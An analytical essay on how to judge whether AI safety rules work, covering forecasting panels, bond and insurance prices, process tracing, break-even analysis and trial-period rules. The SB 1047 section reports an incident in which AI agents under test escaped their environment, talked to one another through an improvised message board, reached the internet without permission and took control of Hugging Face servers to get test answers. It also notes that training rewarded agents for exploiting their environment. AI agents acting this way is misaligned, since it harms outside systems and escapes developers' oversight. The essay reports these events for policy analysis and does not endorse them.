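From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. They still disagreed widely about AI, with the median expert giving a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster giving 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki. Someone who accepts the experts' estimate should be willing to pay about eight times as much for the same proportional reduction in that risk as someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate.

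By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including some about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. On that question and three about benchmark tests, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

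The experts' advantage on the four questions is only weak evidence that they are also right about extinction. If the questions were independent, multiplying that advantage across them would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four were mostly about whether AI would improve faster than people expected, so together they provide little more evidence than one question, with a ratio of perhaps 2 to 4. They also tested views about capability, and the two groups may disagree mainly about whether capable AI would kill anyone.

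Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects like climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

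The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together people who strongly disagreed about AI. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. If that is right, evidence from the next few years is unlikely to bring people with opposing views of AI rules together.

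### Newer panels

The most useful forecasts for evaluating AI rules come from studies that name particular safeguards. In one, the institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median answers:

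| Situation | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The experts thought these measures would cut the risk by about two-thirds and remove almost all the danger AI had added. Because the last two rows assume the same AI capability, comparing them avoids much of the problem of bills passing only when danger is high. Modellers could use the result in place of an arbitrary assumption about how well safeguards work, but it is still an untested judgement.

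The same experts underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most expected that no model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. In a later study, forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of Active Site's trial with laboratory beginners (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift...*). Their median forecast was that 27% of those with AI models would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest off, with a median of 40%.

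Learning the result barely changed most forecasters' estimates of the danger. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak caused by people in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked what they would estimate if a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median of 0.7%. Evaluators could do the same for AI laws by asking forecasters, before an audit or experiment, how much each possible result would change their estimate of the risk. That would at least stop people from deciding afterwards that an unwelcome result didn't matter.

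Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed many more people about a much vaguer policy. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each covering only those they knew about. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 in two scenarios. In the first, organisations and governments added no new safeguards, and in the second they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Between the first scenario and the second, the average estimate fell from 21% to 12% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers.

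These differences are poor estimates of what any real law would achieve. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the safeguards short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The largest reductions were for risks that started high, perhaps only because those risks had further to fall. The same experts also rated both scenarios, so they could hardly avoid rating the one with safeguards as safer.

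What happens by late 2030 will partly test the size of the panel's estimates. The panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by then, even with safeguards, which implies that on average at least 1.2 of them will cause one (24 × 0.05). One disaster could count under several risks, and some of the harms, such as damage to democracy, are hard to measure. But if nothing close to the threshold has happened by that date, people should trust the panel's numbers less.

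LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, also asked about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event happened at all, they thought there was an even chance it would come by 2035, which implies a risk of very roughly 4% a year until then. Even at that rate, an evaluator counting events would need about 1,200 years of data from before a rule and another 1,200 from after it to detect a halving of the risk.

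The experts also expected the danger to depend heavily on how fast AI improves. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. They gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of a model on safety grounds by 2030. That forecast is only about whether governments will act, so someone could agree with it and still believe the restriction would do no good.

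### What lenders thought of bank reform

Market prices also reflect forecasts by people who lose money if they are wrong. But markets are bad at pricing rare, distant events. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2036 costs two cents, and a trader knows the true chance is 1%. To profit from the error, the trader has to sell the contract and set aside 98 cents for ten years, for an average gain of one cent. A savings account would pay far more, so the wrong price can persist.

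Bond markets are much larger, and regulators have used them to judge rules meant to prevent another rare disaster. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made big banks hold more capital and issue bonds whose owners would bear losses if the bank failed. They also wrote plans for closing such banks without using public money. In 2021 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, evaluated these reforms. None of the largest banks had yet failed under the new rules, so the evaluation relied partly on those banks' borrowing costs.

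Lenders who expect a government bailout accept a lower interest rate, because they are less likely to lose their money. In a simple version of the calculation, the extra interest they demand for the risk of failure is:

extra interest = chance of failure × chance of no bailout × share of the loan lost

If a bank has a 1% chance of failing each year and lenders would then lose 60% of their money, lenders who expect no bailout should demand an extra 0.6% a year in interest. If they demand only 0.3%, they seem to think a bailout is 50% likely. But lenders who expect no bailout would also demand 0.3% if the bank's chance of failing were only 0.5%. The analyst therefore needs a separate estimate of how safe the bank is, and an error in that estimate will look like a change in lenders' expectations of a bailout.

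The board concluded that the reforms had made large banks stronger and easier to close, and that the benefits outweighed the costs. Big banks' borrowing advantage had shrunk since the crisis but had not disappeared, which suggested that investors still thought bailouts were possible.

Credit Suisse's crisis tested this in March 2023, when customers were rapidly withdrawing their money even though the bank still met its capital requirements. The Swiss authorities had a plan to close the bank at its bondholders' expense. Instead, they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it over a weekend, with huge emergency loans and a government guarantee against up to 9 billion francs of losses. The regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds, which a Swiss court ruled unlawful in 2025. The reforms had created safer bonds to absorb losses, but the owners of those bonds were paid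 in full.

The lenders who doubted that governments would let a big bank fail were largely right. The board's evaluation had been more accurate about the banks' ability to absorb losses than about governments' willingness to impose them. Defenders of the reforms can reply that the bank's shareholders lost most of their investment, the crisis didn't spread, and the government ended the guarantee without paying anything. In a review later that year, the board maintained that the original plan would have worked.

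One failure can be strong evidence when people's predictions differ sharply. If one person thought the reforms had cut the chance of a rescue to 10%, and another thought it was still 90%, a rescue favours the second view by a ratio of 9. By contrast, ten years without a catastrophe favour the view that an AI law halved a 1% annual risk, over the view that it had no effect, by a ratio of only 1.05. For AI, the comparable test would be whether a government enforces its rules against a leading developer when doing so is expensive. That test could come long before any catastrophe.

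### Could insurance prices do the same for AI?

AI developers' bond and share prices are a poor guide to the effect of safety rules, because they depend mostly on expected profits. Liability insurance premiums are a better guide, since the insurer pays when a developer has to compensate people for harm. An insurer that covers up to $1 billion and estimates a 1% yearly chance of paying the full amount should charge at least $10 million a year. A $5 million discount for companies that adopt a safeguard would suggest that the insurer thinks the safeguard halves the risk.

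The discount could also reflect a selection effect. Careful companies may be more likely to hire auditors, so an insurer might find that audited companies make fewer claims and charge them less, even if the audits do nothing. Conditional forecasts have the same problem. The insurer has no reason to solve it, because it can profit from the correlation without knowing the cause. The evidence would be stronger if a new law required every developer to be audited and insurers then lowered their prices for companies that had not been audited before.

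Insurance premiums also depend on expected liability, which can change when the risk of harm does not. California's SB 813 makes an audit relevant in lawsuits, so an audit could reduce what a developer expects to pay in court, and therefore its premiums, even if it didn't make its models any safer. Premiums would rise if judges became more sympathetic to victims, even if the danger stayed the same.

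Prices are least informative about the largest disasters. An insurer that covers $1 billion pays the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so its premium might hardly change if a rule prevented only the worst disasters and smaller ones still exceeded the limit. With no past AI catastrophes to study, insurers would have to rely on the same models and experts as everyone else, and would add a charge for their uncertainty. In late 2025 some large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. They may think the risk is high, or they may only be unable to estimate it.

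Insurance could be a useful signal for frequent, moderate harms, such as data leaks and faulty automated decisions, because insurers will soon have thousands of claims for them. For catastrophes, a regulator could ask several insurers to quote for the same cover with and without a specific safeguard, and to publish their reasoning. Unlike members of an expert panel, each insurer would risk its own money on its estimate. But their agreement would be weak evidence if they all bought the same risk model.

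## Reconstructing single cases

An evaluator can look back at a single event and work out whether a rule caused it, much as crash investigators work out why an aircraft came down. Political scientists call this process tracing. It doesn't need a second country or a control group for comparison, because the evidence comes from documents, testimony and the decisions that led up to the event.

### Hoops and smoking guns

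Suppose a company postpones a model by two months, soon after a safety law takes effect. The law may have caused the delay, or the model may not have been ready. An evaluator would take four steps:

1. Write down the rival explanations, including the dull ones.
2. For each explanation, list what should turn up in the documents, the order of events and people's accounts if it is true.
3. Look for all of it, including anything that would count against the favoured explanation.
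4. Compare how well each explanation predicted what turned up.

If the law caused the delay, the people who decided to delay must have known about the law. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who set out these tests in a 1997 handbook, calls this a hoop test. Showing that they didn't know about the law would rule out the hypothesis, but showing that they did would support it only weakly, because executives who know the law well also delay models for other reasons.

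A smoking-gun test works the other way round. An email sent before the decision, ordering the launch to wait until staff finish a legally required risk assessment, would nearly prove that the law caused the delay. Not finding one would only slightly weaken that explanation, since companies rarely write such things down or let outsiders read them.

Both tests can be restated as likelihood ratios. The percentages here are invented:

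| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the law caused the delay | Chance if it didn't | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives knew about the law (hoop) | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| Email ordering the delay (smoking gun) | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |

Someone who began 50% confident that the law caused the delay would become 66% confident on learning that the executives knew about the law, and 4% confident on learning that they didn't. Finding the email would raise that person's confidence from 50% to 97%, while searching without finding the email would lower their confidence only to 41%.

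Three executives who repeat the same press release count as roughly one source, because their accounts aren't independent. A statement is also weaker evidence if the speaker would have made it even if it were false. A company that campaigns against a law has a reason to blame the law for a delay, so that claim counts for less than an admission that hurts the company's own case.

### Part of a cause

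The law and the unfinished model may both have contributed to the delay. Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, is meant for such cases. It aims to find out whether a rule helped cause a result. The evaluator sets out each link between the two, gathers evidence on every link and on other influences, invites critics to challenge the account, and revises it.

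The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the standard example of such a part in 1965. A short circuit starts a house fire. It couldn't have caused the fire alone, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. A fire could also have started in some other way. But given everything else in the house that day, there would have been no fire without the short circuit. Similarly, an AI law might delay a dangerous model only because an engineer had also found a flaw and a manager was willing to lose a month's sales.

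Contribution analysis doesn't measure the size of an effect. If a large customer would have insisted on the same delay a week later, the law contributed to the delay but made only a week's difference.

### The Year 2000 problem

For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s companies and governments checked and repaired their software, which the research firm Gartner estimated would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or wasted money.

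The quiet New Year in 2000 is almost no evidence of whether the Y2K repairs prevented serious failures. People who thought the repairs had worked and people who thought the danger was imaginary both expected it.

The places that did little to fix the Y2K bug are more informative. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States, yet their problems were no more serious. Within the United States, an estimated 1.5 million small businesses had made no repairs. On the first working day of 2000, the government's Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number.

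This was a hoop test for the claim that unrepaired computers would bring whole economies to a halt, and the claim failed. If that claim implied only a 5% chance of a quiet January in these places, and the view that most repairs were unnecessary implied a 95% chance, the evidence favours the second view by 19 to 1. A more modest claim, that repairs mattered mainly in banks, utilities and government agencies with large, old, custom-built systems, might have implied a 70% chance of a quiet January. The evidence would then favour the view that most repairs were unnecessary over this more modest claim by only about 1.4 to 1.

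Spillovers also weaken the comparison, as they do for AI rules. An Italian company that did nothing may have been running software that an American supplier had already fixed, and countries that started late could use tools that others had paid to develop.

Records of Y2K faults and repairs are strong evidence that the faults were real and could stop a system from working. In 1989 the US Social Security Administration found that its program for recovering overpaid benefits couldn't handle dates after 1999. In the mid-1990s the tills at a Michigan greengrocer kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. The records are weaker evidence that the repairs prevented a disaster, because without them staff might still have fixed many of the faults within hours of the first failure.

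The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most Y2K spending was unproductive or misdirected, and that it would have been better to fix many systems only after they failed. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on Y2K, thinks the New Year passed quietly because of all that work.

A fault missed in Sheffield, England, is evidence against waiting for failures before making repairs. From January 2000 a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of the risk that their baby had Down's syndrome. Nobody found the error until May. Staff may not notice a plausible wrong answer as quickly as they would a crashed till. Repairs also carried risks. The American military briefly lost the ability to process some spy-satellite images at New Year, and the Pentagon later blamed a faulty repair.

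The dispute persists partly because defenders of the repairs point to real faults that engineers fixed, while critics ask whether fixing them was worth the price. Both can be right, since repairing a payment system may have been worth the money while certifying an office printer may not have been. Few organisations recorded what each repair had prevented, or separated repairs from upgrades they would have bought anyway.

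Organizations that repaired their software for the year 2000 could have learned more about what the repairs prevented by keeping an unrepaired copy of each important program, setting its clock forward and watching what happened. An AI developer could do something similar by testing a model in isolation, with and without a safeguard that a rule requires.

### Would SB 1047 have made a difference?

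The Hugging Face break-in has started a similar argument about a law that never took effect. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident if Governor Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that had backed the bill, said California could have started setting up mandatory audits and obliged companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. Supporters are making three claims, and each needs different evidence:

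| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI would have had to report the break-in | The models' size and training cost, and proof that the incident raised the risk of a catastrophe |
| Audits would have begun in time | An auditor at work before July 2026, with access to the test environment |
| The break-in would not have happened | A duty that applied to internal tests and would have changed somebody's decision |

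#### Reporting

The vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) gave developers 72 hours to report an incident that "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Unlike most of SB 53's categories, its definition of an incident didn't require that anyone had already been harmed, and the reporting duty had no exception for tests. The bill listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as one source of such incidents, so supporters who say it covered this kind of event are not relying on hindsight.

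The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, whether or not the developer released them. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was for internal research only. CyberScoop reports that it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, so it probably passes this hoop test, though only OpenAI's training records could confirm that.

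The word "demonstrably" sets a harder test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Wiener's side could argue that models able to do this unprompted have plainly raised the risk of something worse. OpenAI's lawyers could have replied that the agents only wanted the answers to a test, and that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure.

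OpenAI's conduct in Europe is the best guide to what it would have done under SB 1047. It reported the Hugging Face break-in there but not the May incident involving a public software library. According to LawAI, OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Under SB 1047, OpenAI would probably have reported the break-in but perhaps not the earlier incidents, even though a warning would have been most useful then.

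#### Audits

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2026, two years before Illinois's audits begin. That fits a former OpenAI employee's rough estimate to Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. But the bill set no deadline within the year for the first audit, and the state would have had until January 1, 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors. OpenAI could therefore have obeyed the law without having had an audit by July.

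Legislators also doubted that enough auditors would be ready. A California Assembly committee proposed starting SB 1047's audits in 2028. When considering SB 53 a year later, a committee proposed delaying audits until 2030 to give what the California Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry" time to grow.

METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI this summer, so some outsiders were capable of doing an audit. The two groups had to agree not to judge the company's safeguards, whereas SB 1047 would have given auditors the unredacted records they needed and required them to assess internal controls. An audit before July was possible but far from certain.

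#### Prevention

SB 1047 would have banned some uses of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the ban exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", and the agents were taking a test. Before training began, a developer would also have needed reasonable security, the ability to shut the model down promptly, and a written protocol describing when it would do so.

OpenAI's own account of the weeks before the break-in, which Axios summarises, helps show whether those duties would have mattered. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

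OpenAI evidently had a way to stop the test, so a law requiring a "kill switch" might have added little. A written rule about when to use it could have helped more, if OpenAI had thought to cover agents passing messages to one another. Fear of a penalty might also have made staff more cautious. For harmful violations, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

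A smoking gun would be a message showing that staff considered stopping the test but carried on because no law required them to stop, and nobody has published one. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which is evidence that somebody could have prevented the break-in, but not that SB 1047 would have.

An audit would have helped only if several things had gone right. Suppose there was a 50% chance of an audit before July, a 40% chance that it would find the weakness in the test environment, a 60% chance that OpenAI would then fix it, and a 50% chance that the agents would find no other way out. The chance of preventing the break-in through an audit is then 6%:

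0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06

These are guesses, and penalties or a better protocol would add to the total. But an auditor checking compliance with a written protocol could easily have missed one of the causes. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, including one that copied a program it was supposed to recreate.

#### The replies

Newsom's office did not directly address any of the three claims. A spokesperson defended his record on AI by telling Mission Local that he had signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but did not dispute that SB 1047 might have done more. The Office of the Governor of California (2024) had objected that SB 1047 did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. A law written to meet that objection might not have covered the break-in,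 because OpenAI had not deployed the main model.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and several industry associations had opposed the bill for other reasons (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). They expected it to hamper innovation because it regulated how developers build models instead of the harms from using them. OpenAI also argued that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed the bill and doesn't regret it, still prefers federal regulation and wants it to cover reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the incident. These objections could be right even if SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in, because they concern the bill's effect on innovation and who should regulate.

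The incident counts against the eight members of Congress who called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in 2024. Wiener says the incident proved the critics wrong. Wiener has a good case about the danger of models acting on their own, but a real danger doesn't prove that the bill would have contained it.

Newsom has since moved towards the bill's supporters. His September order to state agencies covers wider incident reporting, outside evaluations and a kill switch. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, traces some of these ideas to the vetoed bill. The announcement highlighted the Hugging Face break-in, according to KEYT's *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (2026). Newsom's change of mind is weak evidence about whether SB 1047 would have worked, since public alarm gave him a reason to act either way.

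### Rules that changed a release

A rule's effect is easier to test when a developer changed its plans and somebody recorded why. The clearest cases involve privacy law. During Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023, the country's data protection authority published a list of demands, including a check on users' ages and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI restored the service with both. It is very unlikely that OpenAI would have added those features in those weeks without the order.

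Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in June 2023. The Irish regulator said it had not yet seen an assessment of the privacy risks, and Google postponed the launch. Google launched Bard there a month later, with more information and controls for users. Google had already told the regulator when it meant to launch, so other unfinished work probably doesn't explain the delay.

Meta's explanation for its own decision is weaker evidence. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its next Llama models, which could handle images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Meta was criticising those regulations at the time, so it had a reason to blame them. But it also gave up European users, which makes its explanation more believable than a complaint alone would be.

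One of the best-documented cases for catastrophic risks involves a voluntary commitment. In 2023 Anthropic promised stronger protections for any model that could substantially help people make biological or similar weapons. In May 2025 it said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, and released the model with extra filters and tighter security for its weights. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without these added protections.

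The commitment passes two hoop tests, because it came before the change and Anthropic applied the protections only to the model that might have crossed the threshold. But a careful company might have protected its most capable model anyway, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking careful. Shortly before the release, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered some threats from insiders. This suggests that the policy did constrain the company, which would not have needed to relax a rule it was ignoring, but also that Anthropic could loosen the constraint when it became inconvenient.

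OpenAI's delay of its Astra model in August 2026 is a poor example of a rule working. Axios reports that the company held the model back while it re-evaluated its safety practices, but doesn't name a rule as the reason. The timing suggests that the break-in prompted the delay. According to Constantin, OpenAI was also rewriting its own safety rules because of the break-in. The law may still have contributed, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it to preserve documents. To test that, researchers would need internal messages from before OpenAI decided to delay the model.

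In the two strongest cases, a regulator could stop a launch and said publicly what it wanted. California cannot stop a launch under SB 53, so we should expect few similar cases in the law's first eleven months, whether or not the law works. The cases that become public are also a biased sample, because a company has more reason to publicise a change when it wants to blame a regulator or look responsible. If a lawyer persuades a team to run one more test before a launch, people outside the company may never hear of it.

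## Deciding, and designing rules, before the evidence is in

Legislators can't put off every decision until evaluators have finished. Leaving AI unregulated for ten years is a decision too, and its effect on catastrophes would be just as hard to measure. Before adopting a rule, legislators can work out how much risk it would have to remove to be worth its cost, and they can write it so that its effects are easier to judge later.

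### Break-even analysis

A standard cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate of how much a rule lowers the risk, and nobody has a reliable one for AI catastrophes. Break-even analysis starts from the cost instead and calculates the smallest reduction that would justify it:

required cut in yearly risk = yearly cost of the rule / loss from one catastrophe

Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion:

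$200 million / $1 trillion = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000

Someone who puts the yearly chance of that catastrophe at 1% should support the rule if it removes at least a fiftieth of the risk. Someone who puts it at 0.01% should reject the rule, because even removing all the risk would save only $100 million a year on average. These two people disagree about the size of the danger, so they don't need to argue about exactly how well the rule works.

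The cost has to include delayed products as well as paperwork. If delays brought the total to $20 billion a year, the rule would have to cut the yearly risk of a $1 trillion loss by two percentage points to break even, which is impossible if the risk is only 1%. A long lag also makes a rule harder to justify, because economists usually count a future loss as smaller than a present one. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a $1 trillion loss in twenty years counts as about $550 billion today. If this year's spending lowered the risk only twenty years from now, it would have to lower that risk by nearly twice as much to break even.

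Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* explains that since 1993, American federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations. The White House budget office's 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, recommends break-even analysis when an agency can't quantify important benefits. The Biden administration updated the circular in November 2023, and the Trump administration rescinded the update in January 2025.

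#### Counter-terrorism spending

The best-known use of the method concerns terrorism, another rare disaster. In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) asked how many attacks the United States would have to prevent to justify its spending on domestic security since September 11, 2001. They needed to know the increase in spending, the cost of an attack, and how far the extra spending reduced the risk. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, they put domestic spending before the September 11 attacks at about $25 billion a year and the later increase at about $75 billion.

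Analysts cited in Privacy SOS's *1,667 Times Square type attacks a year necessary to justify ‘security’ spending* calculated that the increase in security spending would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, to be justified. Each would have to be an attack like the failed 2010 car bombing in New York's Times Square, but one that would otherwise have succeeded. They concluded that the increase was probably too large.

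Dividing $75 billion by 1,667 gives a saving of about $45 million per attack, so the result depends heavily on assuming fairly small attacks. If each attack cost $200 billion, preventing one every two years and eight months would be enough to justify the spending. A defender of the spending could find that plausible, though it is still a high rate for attacks that large.

Mueller and Stewart counted only the additional spending. They explained in Slate that they assumed the security measures from before 2001 would have continued. Analysts should treat AI rules the same way. If developers would have spent $150 million of the $200 million anyway, the rule costs only $50 million a year and has to remove only a quarter as much risk to justify its cost. But the analyst then can't credit the rule with any risk reduction that the $150 million would have bought anyway.

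#### When the imagined loss is enormous

Critics of break-even analysis object that a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any rule. For a rule costing $200 million a year, the required cut shrinks as the loss grows:

| Loss from one catastrophe | Required cut in its yearly chance |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 in 100 |
| $100 billion | 2 in 1,000 |
| $1 trillion | 2 in 10,000 |
| $100 trillion | 2 in 1,000,000 |

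Nobody could tell whether a rule had lowered a risk by two in a million or raised it by the same amount. An opponent of the rule could also imagine that advanced AI will prevent a pandemic costing $100 trillion, and argue that delaying AI might raise the chance of that pandemic by two in a million. Since both sides can use the same calculation equally easily, it doesn't help us choose between them.

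In the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011), Mueller and Stewart accuse security officials of "probability neglect", which includes concentrating on the worst case and exaggerating what terrorists can do. AI analysts can guard against this by publishing the break-even figure for several sizes of loss, with the probability they assign to each and their reasons. They should also explain how the rule would prevent the catastrophe, and apply the same standard to disasters the rule might cause. Break-even analysis is most useful when the result is clear-cut, for example when a cheap rule has to remove only a fiftieth of a risk that most experts accept as real.

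### Who has to prove what

Break-even analysis can't settle what a government should do when nobody knows whether a rule will meet its target. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that year that governments should not write new rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

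Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demands for more evidence before regulating AI can become a way to delay. They compare these demands to arguments against regulating tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more research while the harm continued. They also think the available evidence is biased towards finding AI safe. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a dangerous system can work well for a long time, as the space shuttle Challenger did on nine flights before it exploded in 1986.

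The history of tobacco and fossil fuels is a weaker argument than it looks, because both dangers turned out to be real. A fair test would also include feared dangers that came to little, and count how often a demand for evidence prevented a useless rule. The claim about biased evidence is stronger. It holds even if everyone acts in good faith, because a short record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety.

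Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 examples of process rules include registering models, reporting incidents, documenting shutdown procedures and having outsiders assess risks.

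Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise hold a similar view. In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues call that group's proposed milestones too vague and object that five of the 17 did not list their ties to companies. The article later gained a notice that several authors had unlisted affiliations. But Bommasani went on to be a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommends several kinds of policy that generate evidence. The report also counts modelling, simulations and historical cases as evidence, so governments needn't wait for observed harm. Both groups therefore want more disclosure now and more caution about rules that would be hard to reverse.

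#### The case for restraint

People who favour restraint reasonably reply that a rule's costs begin as soon as companies start to comply, while its benefits may never appear. Once a rule exists, the auditors and compliance lawyers who earn money from it have a reason to oppose repeal, as do large developers that have already paid to comply and may welcome the burden on smaller rivals. Governments can also pay for research into AI's dangers without imposing duties on anyone.

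They can add that a modest disclosure rule may lead to much heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to go further, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. This answer is right but incomplete, because policymakers can also overreact to a frightening incident. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible", but some of their other proposals, such as outside risk assessments, would cost more.

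Rules meant to generate evidence also don't always do so. Several jurisdictions already required incident reports, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of this year's break-ins from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' own disclosures and the companies the agents attacked. If people support a rule because of the evidence it will produce, a gap like this is an early sign of failure, and legislators can act on it without waiting for a catastrophe.

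Process rules also produce evidence mainly about AI's dangers, so legislators have to plan separately for evidence of whether a rule works.

### Regulation as an option

Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest treating AI regulation as an investment with built-in options. In finance, an option is the right to buy or sell something later without being obliged to. A government can likewise adopt a rule now and expand, revise or abandon it as evidence comes in, or it can wait and adopt one later.

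An invented example shows how much this can matter. A rule costs $200 million a year. There is a 25% chance that it works, in which case it prevents an average of $500 million of harm a year, and a 75% chance that it does nothing. The expected benefit is $125 million a year, so keeping the rule for ten years would lose $750 million on average. Now suppose that a two-year trial would reveal whether the rule works, and that the government would drop it if it didn't:

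first two years: 2 × ($125 million − $200 million) = −$150 million

next eight years: 0.25 × 8 × ($500 million − $200 million) = $600 million

The average result is now a gain of $450 million, so a rule that isn't worth adopting permanently can still be worth trying. But if the government would keep a failed rule half the time, those extra years add an expected cost of $600 million (0.75 × 0.5 × 8 × $200 million), which turns the average gain into a loss of $150 million. In this example, the trial is worthwhile only if the government would drop a failed rule at least five times in eight.

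A two-year trial could show whether auditors found serious flaws and whether developers fixed them, but not how much a rule lowers the risk of catastrophe. Such early evidence can expose a rule that changes nothing, but it can't prove that a rule works. It is still valuable, because most of the gain from the option comes from removing useless rules.

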